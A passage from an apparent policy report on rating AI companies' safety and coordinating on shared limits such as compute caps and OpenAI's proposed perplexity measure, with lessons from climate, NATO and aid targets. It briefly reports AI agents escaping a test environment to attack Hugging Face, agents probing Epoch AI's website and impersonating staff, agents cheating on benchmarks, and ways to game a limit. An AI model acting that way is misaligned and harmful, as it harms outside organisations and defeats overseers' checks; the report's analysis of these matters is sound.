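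| Stelling and colleagues | How complete is the framework? | Practice in other industries, and the best of the competitors |
| Future of Life Institute | How responsible is the company overall? | The reviewers' own judgement |
| Gray Swan | How often does a model misbehave in tests? | Other models |

China comes closest to an exception. Zhang and colleagues describe a recommended national standard from April 2025 that sets numerical thresholds for evaluating generative AI services. The standard applies the same tests to every provider, but its 31 risk categories mostly concern content, discrimination, individual rights and reliability rather than catastrophes.

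If governments and companies agreed that an agent may cheat in at most 5 percent of runs on a benchmark like Gray Swan's, a model could rank first and still miss the target. Its developer could dispute the measurement but could no longer say that the rater had invented the standard.

The tests would also have to be more precise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, but its true rate could be as high as 7.8 percent, so Gray Swan couldn't say with confidence whether it met the 5 percent limit. The margin of error is about 3.3 points either way. Reducing it to one point would take about eleven times as many scenarios (3.3² ≈ 11), or roughly 270 instead of 25. Repeating the same scenarios would help less, because a model may cheat often in some situations and never in others.

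If the shared number were a limit on compute, Epoch AI could start measuring companies against it immediately, without a new theory of what makes a company responsible. The Future of Life Institute's index would change least. A panel would still have to use its judgement, because no single number covers whistleblower protection, military contracts and safety research.

### What outsiders can't see

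Monitors can't rate what companies don't disclose. The 2025 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index found that companies' average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 the year before to about 40, and that they were especially secretive about training data and compute. Some of the fall may come from changes the researchers made to the indicators. The Future of Life Institute can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, and it has to assume that official company reports are truthful.

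Its survey is meant to fill some of the gaps, but only five of the nine companies answered it in 2026. xAI used to answer it but has stopped. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming 2025) presented five companies' responses to the previous edition as a win for transparency.

Government testers can sometimes get much more access to a model than outsiders, as in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). An outsider with an ordinary account can't have a model's safeguards switched off, and might mistake its refusal to attack a network for inability.

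California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments before they release a model, and to state how far outside evaluators took part, as Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* explains. Developers must also tell the state within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but these reports are confidential. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary that combines the reports and leaves out companies' names, so the public will be able to see whether incidents are becoming more common.

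Other governments use different deadlines. Zhang and colleagues report that New York requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while the EU's code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Anyone comparing companies by their incidents would first need common definitions of what to report.

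In *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie, November 2026), Ziosi and colleagues accept that companies hold much of the expertise needed to manage these risks. They say that for government checks on companies' claims to work, California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and decide how detailed companies' frameworks have to be. The last decision matters for public monitoring because a rater can compare two frameworks only if both contain the relevant facts.

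Independent experts are also scarce. Since working on the report, one member of its writing group has moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives incident reports. One of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves can bring useful knowledge to companies and regulators, but they leave fewer people who can check a company without having worked for it or its competitors.

Auditors hired under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, may get deeper access. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX each agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If each auditor only checks a company against that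 company's internal standards, the results of the six audits will not be comparable.

Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest to monitor. Gray Swan tests models when developers release them, so it doesn't report on unreleased ones. The summaries of internal risks that developers send to California under SB 53 are confidential. But internal models can still harm people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later, Faisal writes. In October, agents in another organisation's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. In both cases the targets made the incidents public.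 If an agent harms an organisation that doesn't notice or prefers to keep quiet, outsiders may never hear about it.

### Whether ratings change behaviour

The best evidence that public ratings work comes from ratings of governments. *Politics by Number* (Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons, 2015) studied the US State Department's yearly report on human trafficking and found that countries were more likely to criminalize trafficking once the report covered them, and more likely still if the department put them on its watch list. The paper argues that regular, public comparison makes governments worry about their reputation. But the United States can also withhold some aid from the countries with the worst ratings, so reputation was probably not the only reason governments acted.

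The World Bank's Doing Business report carried no such threat. It ranked about 190 countries by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Doshi, Kelley and Simmons found that governments changed their regulations in response to the ranking, and some reorganised parts of their bureaucracies to improve their position. India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years after Prime Minister Narendra Modi made the ranking a priority. Indian politicians believed the ranking influenced investors and voters.

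A better rank did not always mean better conditions for business. The Bank measured India's rules in only two cities, Delhi and Mumbai, so the government could climb the ranking without changing much elsewhere. Changes in the Bank's method also affected the ranking. Because the Bank published the underlying data, Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development could recalculate the scores with a constant method in 2018. They found that much of India's rise up to then disappeared.

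Then the data turned out to be unreliable. In 2017, a draft of the next report put China in 85th place, down from 78th. Investigators from the law firm WilmerHale concluded that Bank staff, under pressure from senior leaders, changed the data to keep China at 78th while the Bank was seeking support for a capital increase. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, disputed their account of her role. The investigators also found irregularities in the data for Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan in a later edition. The Bank ended the report in September 2021.

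The ranking was worth manipulating because governments cared about it. The Bank was badly placed to resist pressure, since it depended on money from the governments it rated and sold some of them advice on how to improve their scores. A panel of outside economists told it to stop selling advice to governments while rating them. AI monitors have similar ties. Gray Swan sells tests to the developers it rates, and the six companies will choose and pay their own auditors. If a rating decided whether a company could release a model worth billions of dollars, the pressure on the rater would be much greater than today.

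So far, there is little sign that ratings have led AI companies to make costly changes. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly when it affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Meta published a more detailed framework and rose from D to D+ in the Future of Life Institute's index, but legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and Europe, and these may explain the improvement just as well. The leading companies weakened their pledges to pause even though the institute was grading them. Companies may be more willing to publish longer documents in response to ratings than to hold back a profitable model.

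## How rivals come to accept the same number

An AI company would lose less by holding back a profitable model if its rivals had to hold theirs back too. But rivals who all want a limit may still disagree about the number, because each prefers the one that costs it least.

### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where in New York they would go to meet someone if they had not arranged a place and could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. It was no better than many other places, but each person expected the other to think of it. Economists call an option that people settle on in this way a focal point.

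Suppose Alder and Birch each name a limit on training compute, and a limit takes effect only if both name the same one. Alder has the larger models and prefers 10^26 operations, while Birch prefers 10^25. The table shows what each would gain, with Alder's gain first.

| | Birch names 10^25 | Birch names 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder names 10^25 | 6, 9 | 0, 0 |
| Alder names 10^26 | 0, 0 | 9, 6 |

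Both companies gain from either agreement. If they can't predict each other, the game has an equilibrium in which each names its favourite 60 percent of the time. They then match only 48 percent of the time, and each gains 3.6 on average. Either would do better by agreeing to the number it likes less, which is worth 6 to it.

For training compute, 10^26 operations is the obvious focal point because President Biden's order and California's SB 53 both used it, although nobody has shown that danger begins at that level. Nardo proposed letting training compute grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year starting in 2022, and called that starting point a "Schelling date" for the same reason.

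The example assumes that both companies would keep to the limit once they had agreed on it. If each would gain more by exceeding the limit while the other complied, even a very prominent number would not stop them from doing so.

### When people know where the danger begins

Fear of a shared disaster can remove the temptation to cheat, but only if people know fairly precisely where the danger begins. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg showed this with a laboratory game in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student had a €20 fund and, separately, ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each. Students could keep their chips or contribute them to the group. Each contributed chip paid every member €0.05, but if the group contributed too few, every member lost €15 from their own €20 fund.

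In one version, the group needed 150 chips to avoid the loss. In another, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the players learned its value only after contributing. Before contributing, the players could propose a group target and say how much they planned to contribute, but neither was binding.

Most groups reached the threshold when they knew where it was, but when they knew only the range it fell in, contributions collapsed and disaster became almost certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which in some versions could be anywhere from €10 to €20, made little difference.

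If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and nine players give 15 each, the tenth can reach it by giving ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, which costs €6 and saves €15. When the threshold is uncertain, an extra €1 chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the giver. The €0.05 payment raises the giver's return to €0.20, so the giver still loses €0.80, although the ten players together gain €2.

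By the same arithmetic, the last expensive chip pays for itself only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) and found that behaviour did change sharply around a dividing line, with groups often avoiding disaster when the uncertainty was small and almost never when it was large.

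AI looks much more like the uncertain version of the game. The threshold in that version was uncertain by a factor of two, whereas the compute thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected differ by a factor of 10,000. Developers also disagree about whether a single threshold exists.

The comparison has limits, since the players were students with a few euros at stake. Only the group's total mattered in the game, so one generous player could make up for a selfish one. But if a single company can cause an AI catastrophe, its rivals' restraint can't make up for its recklessness.

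The experiment also shows why a focal point may not be enough. Players facing the uncertain threshold could still propose a target for the group, but proposing one didn't give them a reason to meet it. If AI companies adopt 10^26 because it is a familiar number, they will probably need inspections and penalties to enforce it.

### Delay and the leaders' advantage

Nardo chose a starting point in the past because a limit set at the level of today's best model rewards delay. But starting in the past doesn't make a limit neutral between leaders and followers.

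The form of the limit determines how much it favours the leaders. Suppose that Alder's largest model took 10^27 operations and Birch's took 10^26.

- With a common ceiling of 10^27, Birch can catch up.
- If each company may grow by 58 percent a year from its own level, Alder's models stay ten times as large for as long as both use their full allowance.
- With a common ceiling of 10^25, neither company may train another model as large as those it has. If Alder can keep selling its old one, the ceiling protects it from competition.

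Nardo's ceiling works like the last of these. It would bar anyone from matching the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 until 2035, but the target applies to new training, so xAI wouldn't have to withdraw the model.

Nardo defended this by citing nuclear non-proliferation, which Nardo thought had worked even though the countries that already had the bomb were allowed to keep it. A critic replied that it worked because those countries could threaten the others with embargo, invasion or annihilation, while GPT-4 gave OpenAI no such power over its rivals. The critic added that most countries outside the treaty had developed nuclear weapons anyway. Nardo answered that a target is not an enforcement plan, and that the 2°C goal had helped countries coordinate despite similar problems.

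The critic is right that AI companies can't enforce their lead. But governments would probably enforce a treaty, and the few countries that control the supply of advanced chips have some of the leverage that the nuclear powers had. The critic's objection is stronger against a voluntary agreement among companies. A company that joins late gives up its chance to catch up, and the leaders can neither punish it for refusing nor easily compensate it for agreeing.

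### When to raise the limit

Governments may accept a limit more readily if they know how it could end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies this question for a cap on training compute signed by China and the NATO countries. He examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly dealt with one country wanting to leave before the treaty had achieved its goal.

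Finke judges possible conditions for raising the cap by four standards, in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy, meaning that the condition reflects whether AI has really become safe enough, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it on paper.
2. Sovereignty, meaning that countries can still leave if their view of the risks changes.
3. Verifiability, meaning that everyone can tell whether the parties have met the condition.
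4. Precedent in earlier treaties.

These standards conflict. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but reaching it doesn't show whether AI is safe, and developers could spend the period preparing to race as soon as it ended. A council of experts could judge safety more accurately, but governments might weigh unemployment or extinction differently from the council and resent its verdict.

Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for going further. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases that figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. The notice period should be short enough that signatories can respond before an outsider overtakes them.

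Nardo's idea is that people can support the same number for different reasons. Leaving the reasons out makes the number easier to accept at first but harder to revise later. When a cap came up for renewal, for example, a supporter worried about unemployment might want to see retraining schemes, while one worried about extinction might want proof that developers could control their models.

### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

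In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. The two later disagreed publicly about what to measure.

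Company leaders went further in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that Pachocki called for an industry slowdown on the same day that OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. Anthropic then suggested ways to monitor the speed of AI development, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

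Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, a slowdown proposed by the leader invites the same suspicion as a ceiling that protects existing models. Anthropic's own conduct added to the suspicion. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. This could be hypocrisy, but a company that wanted a common limit and feared slowing down alone would behave the same way.

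President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown. On 29 September, he and the leading companies signed the White House Accord. Its deadlines cover auditors and internal standards, and do not limit how capable or risky a model may be.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to have outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

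| Event | Number for everyone | Common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | None | None |
| Company leaders' proposals, September | None agreed | Suggested by Anthropic, not agreed |
| President Trump's rejection | None | None |
| White House Accord, September | Deadlines only | None |
| Paris Call, November | None | None |
| UN appeal, November | One-year deadline only | None |

It is much easier to agree on a date than on a limit, because a date for finishing a document doesn't restrict anyone's models.

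### OpenAI's proposed measure

The most specific proposal came from Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November. He wants companies to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. At each position in the text, researchers take the probability the model gave to the token that came next. They average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the log-perplexity, also called the pre-training loss. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a 50 percent chance would have a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

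Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He does not propose 0.70 or any other figure for the limit.

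OpenAI published the scores of 13 of its models on text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the score had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. At the old rate, moving the limit from 0.70 to 0.68 would have given companies another 11 months before they had to stop, compared with about seven weeks at the new rate. If companies agreed instead to freeze perplexity at the level of the best current model, that level would fall by about 0.013 with every month of negotiation.

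Publishing the scores put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since competitors can now see more clearly how far it has got. That makes the proposal more credible than a general call for caution. But Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, questions whether the measure is fair, because Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage, and one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 182. If the negative logarithms of the token probabilities add up to 91 for both, the first averages 0.70 per token and the second 0.50, so a limit of 0.60 would stop only the second.

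OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to correct and that they had not made a specific proposal. For example, researchers could divide by the number of characters instead, which would give both models the same score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared set of test text (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). Still, Davidmanheim argues that a company proposing a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

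### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes them.

The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in post-training, especially from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A limit on training compute has a similar weakness, as GPT-5 showed.

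Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to notice a trick that obvious, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from legitimate design choices.

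The third is that companies facing a limit on pre-training would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions address real gaps, but negotiators would have to agree on four numbers instead of one. They would also have to decide whether a company must stop when it exceeds any one limit or only when it exceeds several. The first rule is much stricter, and a company that expects to reach one limit early has a reason to prefer the second.

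### Agreement on measuring, disagreement on the limit

The headline of Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026), published on 8 December, says that OpenAI and Anthropic agree on measuring but not on the limit. The article's summary, however, says that the companies are sharing data but disagree on both how to measure progress and when to slow down. The summary better fits the exchange between Pachocki and Kaplan. Both companies have published their loss curves and want shared measures, but they haven't agreed on which measures to use or proposed a figure for the limit.

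This may be the normal way to reach a target. In 1985 governments promised to cooperate on research into the ozone layer, and two years later they agreed to cut the chemicals that damage it. Without a common measure, Alder and Birch can't tell whether they are offering each other the same thing. A measure can also be useful before it is fully comparable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, argues that changes in each company's own scores over time matter most at first. Altman has suggested that discussing perplexity could help companies develop the safety standards they promised under the White House Accord.

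Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit for a similar reason. They would welcome even a flawed limit as a baseline that companies could improve, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify who would do this. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be worse than other ways of slowing AI, partly because companies could keep discovering better algorithms and use them all at once if the limit ended.

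On the other reading, measuring lets companies put off the hard choice, because they can publish curves without delaying any models. At Seoul in 2024, governments also planned to develop thresholds first and decide on them later, and they still have no common number. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Floats an AI Stopping Point* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that agreeing on a stopping point was "a hard coordination problem" that the industry and governments would have to solve. He also warned that a company that slows down alone risks handing control of the technology to whoever doesn't, according to *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (Newsroom America, 2026).

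The first reading is right about the order of the steps, but the second fits the current evidence better. Neither company has set a date for choosing a limit, and models are improving much faster than when the Seoul process began. A provisional limit with a date for revising it would be good evidence that the companies are moving towards a target, but more published curves would not.

Even with a number, the companies would need to agree on when to go beyond it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the AI Lab Watch tracker, objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Pachocki's milestone is meant to supply that condition, but it runs into the conflict Finke describes. A company can easily verify that it has built a new monitoring tool, but showing that the tool would catch a dangerous model is much harder.

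### Red lines

Some campaigners would rather ban specific uses and behaviours than agree on a number. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), signed by more than 200 prominent figures, urged governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its examples include giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting AI systems copy themselves without human permission.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling observed that a rule against any use of poison gas is simple, whereas a rule allowing some gas leads to arguments about how much, where and when. A complete ban is therefore a natural focal point. It also avoids implying that everything below a certain number is safe, and it doesn't go out of date as algorithms improve. Citizens can understand a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons without knowing technical measures such as perplexity, and they can object if a government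 breaks it.

Many prohibitions need a number once someone has to enforce them. If a model copies itself in 1 of 1,000 tests, a regulator must decide whether its developer has broken the ban. The regulator must also decide how many tests to require and how much help the model may have. Bans work best where the forbidden act is distinct and visible, such as connecting an AI system to nuclear launch controls. They work less well for limiting the general pace of progress, because a model that is slightly better than the last one doesn't cross any obvious line.

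## Whether shared numbers change behaviour, and where the method carries over

Governments and companies often accept targets that they already expect to meet, so meeting a target doesn't prove that it changed their behaviour. In 1985, 21 governments promised to cut emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, by at least 30 percent by 1995. They met the target. But as Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer point out in *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (2025), most of western Europe had already committed to large cuts before the negotiations began. France called for reductions after calculating that its nuclear programme would lower its emissions anyway. Britain, the largest foreign source of the acid falling on southern Scandinavia, refused to sign.

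To find out whether a shared number works, researchers therefore have to estimate what would have happened without it.

### Aspirational goals in 696 environmental agreements

Benveniste and colleagues collected 696 international environmental agreements on 73 issues and looked for what they call aspirational goals. By their definition, such a goal is specific, too ambitious to reach in the short term, and free of any legal duty. They narrowed the list in several steps:

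- 371 agreements (53 percent) contained a challenging objective.
- Removing 145 vague objectives and 22 unambitious ones left 204.
- Another 111 also set binding technical targets for the same purpose, which left 93 that relied on aspiration alone.
- These 93 belonged to 18 groups of treaties, each on one issue. Ten groups dealt with small, local problems, which left eight to study closely.

In five of the eight cases, the researchers found no costly change of policy after governments adopted the goal: fisheries, plant pests, desertification, smoke haze in Southeast Asia, and climate change before the Paris Agreement. Indonesia, the dominant country in the haze negotiations, did not ratify the 2002 agreement until 2014.

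Policy changed on ozone, acid rain and oil pollution from ships. In these cases, the researchers traced how governments decided what to do and checked the evidence against six ways a goal might have influenced their decisions.

| Route | How the goal would work | Ozone | Acid rain | Oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic knowledge | Governments learn what others want and coordinate around it | None | None | None |
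| Scientific knowledge | The goal packs expert findings into a simple message | None | None | None |
| Normative knowledge | Leaders come to see the goal as legitimate | None | Unlikely | None |
| Orchestration | Cities and companies adopt it voluntarily | None | None | None |
| Mobilisation | Campaigners and voters use it against a reluctant government | Possible | Marginal | None |
| Catalysis | It strengthens support in leading countries, which then bring others along | Possible | None | None |

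Only mobilisation and catalysis fit the evidence. In June 1988, British officials were still lobbying against compulsory labels on spray cans containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that destroy ozone. Campaigners called for boycotts, and in March 1989 Britain hosted a conference where countries agreed that the "ultimate objective" should be a ban, echoing the preamble of the Montreal Protocol. This shift fits mobilisation. Catalysis fits events in London a year later, when West Germany presented its own phase-out by 1995 as an example and campaigners used it to press other governments. But alarming new measurements of the ozone layer had appeared shortly before Britain changed its position, and the researchers can't show that the goal also made a difference.

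In the shipping case, a 1978 protocol required tankers to keep their oil discharges within set limits and to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Shipowners complied almost fully with the tank requirement, though it was expensive, while some crews went on discharging more oil than the limits allowed. An inspector in port can see a tank, but a discharge far out at sea is much harder to catch. The United States had also threatened to require the tanks on every tanker entering its ports, even if no other country did.

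Benveniste and colleagues conclude that aspirational goals at most encourage governments that are already close to acting. This is a fair warning about documents like the Seoul Declaration, but weaker evidence about numerical targets. Their definition requires a precise target, yet the only figure in the goals they list for the eight groups is the 2°C limit. The goal for plant pests, for instance, is to prevent their spread. The study also tests only aspirational goals. It excludes the 111 agreements with binding targets because it could not have separated the effect of the goal from the effect of the obligation. That was reasonable for their question, but the excluded agreements are the ones most like a monitored limit.

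They treat the Paris Agreement separately. Climate policy since then has clearly departed from the earlier trend, but they think it is too soon to tell whether the 1.5°C goal helped cause this or whether an existing movement adopted the goal as its slogan.

### A game of pledges and grades

In a laboratory, researchers can run the same game with and without a public review, a comparison that history doesn't offer. *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) made this comparison with 195 students in groups of five. Players could grade one another, which they couldn't do in Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier games about uncertain thresholds.

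Each player had five chips worth €0.10, fifteen worth €1 and a separate fund of €19. Every chip a player contributed paid each of the five members €0.05. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of this loss fell steadily, reaching zero if the group contributed all 100 chips.

Once a group has contributed more than 50 chips, each further €1 chip earns every player €0.05 and cuts the chance of disaster by two percentage points, which is worth another €0.40 to each of them. The contributor therefore loses €0.55, although the five players together get back €2.25. The group benefits from every additional chip, but each player earns more by keeping their own.

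The players first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. They then announced individual pledges and contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. Some groups had no review. In the others, players graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient) after the pledges, between the two stages of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's money.

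Review had its clearest effect on the targets. Players proposed about 79 chips without a review and about 13 more when the review came before or after both stages of contributions. Pledges rose too, although the evidence was weaker. Contributions changed least, and their largest increase, 19 percent, came when players knew they would be graded at the end. That increase lowered the average chance of disaster from 84 to 62 percent. A difference that large would arise by chance about 11 percent of the time, so it may not be real. In every version, the average contribution was below the average pledge, which was below the target.

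The final grades also penalized ambitious pledges, as California's SB 53 can. Of two players who contributed the same amount, the one who had pledged more tended to get the worse grade.

In this game, everyone could see exactly what each player gave, nobody could dispute the unit, and the group could always reach its target. Players still fell short, which suggests that measurement and attribution aren't enough when there is no penalty for missing the target. A bad grade from anonymous students is much milder than public criticism of a government or company. But real negotiations also involve more parties and less certain measurements, which make cooperation harder.

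In *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) also found no improvement in cooperation from pledge and review, though they think it can act as a safeguard. Players have done better in a version that let them test one another's willingness to cooperate without risk. The details of the procedure evidently matter, and nobody has tested pledge and review on AI companies.

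### Six cases from ozone to development

Governments have used shared numbers for decades, with very different results.

| Number | Who measured | Could outsiders attribute a miss? | What a miss cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol phase-out dates | Governments reported production and trade, and scientists monitored the air | Usually, except for some illegal production | Pressure from other parties, and possible trade restrictions or loss of funding |
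| NATO's 2 percent of GDP for defence | NATO | Yes | Criticism and American threats |
| 0.7 percent of national income for aid | The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | Yes | Criticism |
| EU limit of 3 percent of GDP on deficits | National statistical offices and the EU's own, Eurostat | Yes | Possible fines, which the EU has never collected for a deficit |
| 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads | The United States and Russia inspected each other | Yes | The other side could build more |
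| Sustainable Development Goals | National statistical offices and UN agencies | They could see results by country, but often not who was responsible | Almost nothing |

The Montreal Protocol has the best record. In 1987 its parties agreed to halve their use of CFCs from 1986 levels by 1999. The 50 percent cut was a compromise between the 95 percent cut the United States proposed and the freeze other countries preferred. In 1990 the parties decided to eliminate the chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. CFC concentrations in the air peaked in the 1990s, and scientists expect that by about 2050 the ozone layer will return to its level before the steep losses of the 1980s.

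Several countries had restricted CFC sprays before the protocol, so it can't account for all of this change. But industrial use was still growing, and when governments made their first commitments, affordable substitutes weren't yet widely available. Because the schedule was fixed, manufacturers knew there would be a market for substitutes. The dates therefore plausibly sped up the change, although Benveniste and colleagues can't separate the effect of the dates from that of the new science.

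Monitoring continued to matter after the phase-out. In 2018 China cracked down on illegal production of one CFC, five years after the emissions became detectable. Scientists have since found signs of illegal production of another chemical but have not been able to locate the source.

A shared target may achieve little at first, as NATO's did. According to NATO (2026), defence ministers agreed in 2006 to spend 2 percent of GDP on defence, but only three allies spent that much in 2014. After Russia annexed Crimea that year, heads of government adopted the target themselves at a summit in Wales. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) counts seven allies meeting it in 2022, the year Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine, and all 31 allies with armed forces in 2025.

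European allies and Canada increased their defence spending by 33 percent in real terms between 2014 and 2022, or 3.6 percent a year. Over the next three years they increased it by 54 percent, or about 15 percent a year. The allies kept the 2 percent target until June 2025, when they replaced it with 5 percent by 2035 (with an exemption for Spain). Spending had already grown by more than a quarter between 2022 and 2024, so the war is the obvious explanation for most of the acceleration.

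The Wales pledge may still have had some effect of its own. Becker (2024), in *Pledge and Forget?*, compares Denmark and Norway with Finland and Sweden, which faced the same Russian threat but were not yet in NATO. He finds that the pledge led allies to spend more, especially on equipment, and argues that NATO's planning process gave them unusual influence over one another's budgets. Four countries are a small sample, but the comparison is better evidence than a count of allies that reached 2 percent, because it includes countries that faced the threat without the target.

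Becker, Poast and Haesebrouck (2025), in *Setting targets*, add that compliance depended on how vulnerable an ally was and how much reaching the target would cost. Blum and Potrafke (2019) found that countries were less likely to comply after a large change of government, which is a problem for any promise that takes a decade to fulfil. More money also did not always buy what the alliance lacked. The naval power of allies other than the United States declined in the years after the pledge.

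The aid target resembles NATO's. It is a share of national income, and the OECD measures it every year under one definition and publishes the results. The UN General Assembly adopted the 0.7 percent target in 1970 and asked rich countries to reach it by the mid-1970s. In 2024 Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met it, while donors as a whole gave about 0.33 percent, roughly the same share as in 1970. Britain wrote the target into law in 2015 but still cut its aid to 0.5 percent in 2021. The law required only that a minister explain any shortfall to Parliament.

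Both numbers are easy to measure and attribute, so the difference must come from governments' incentives to meet them. An ally that spends more on defence protects itself, and one that spends too little risks losing American support. A donor that gives less aid saves money, and most of the harm falls on people who can't vote in its elections.

The European deficit limit has formal penalties, but governments have been reluctant to use them on one another. In 2003 finance ministers halted proceedings against France and Germany, which had both broken the limit. A numerical limit can also fail badly when the party being judged supplies the data, as happened with Greece. In October 2009 its government raised its forecast for that year's deficit from 3.7 to 12.5 percent of GDP, and the final figure was higher still.

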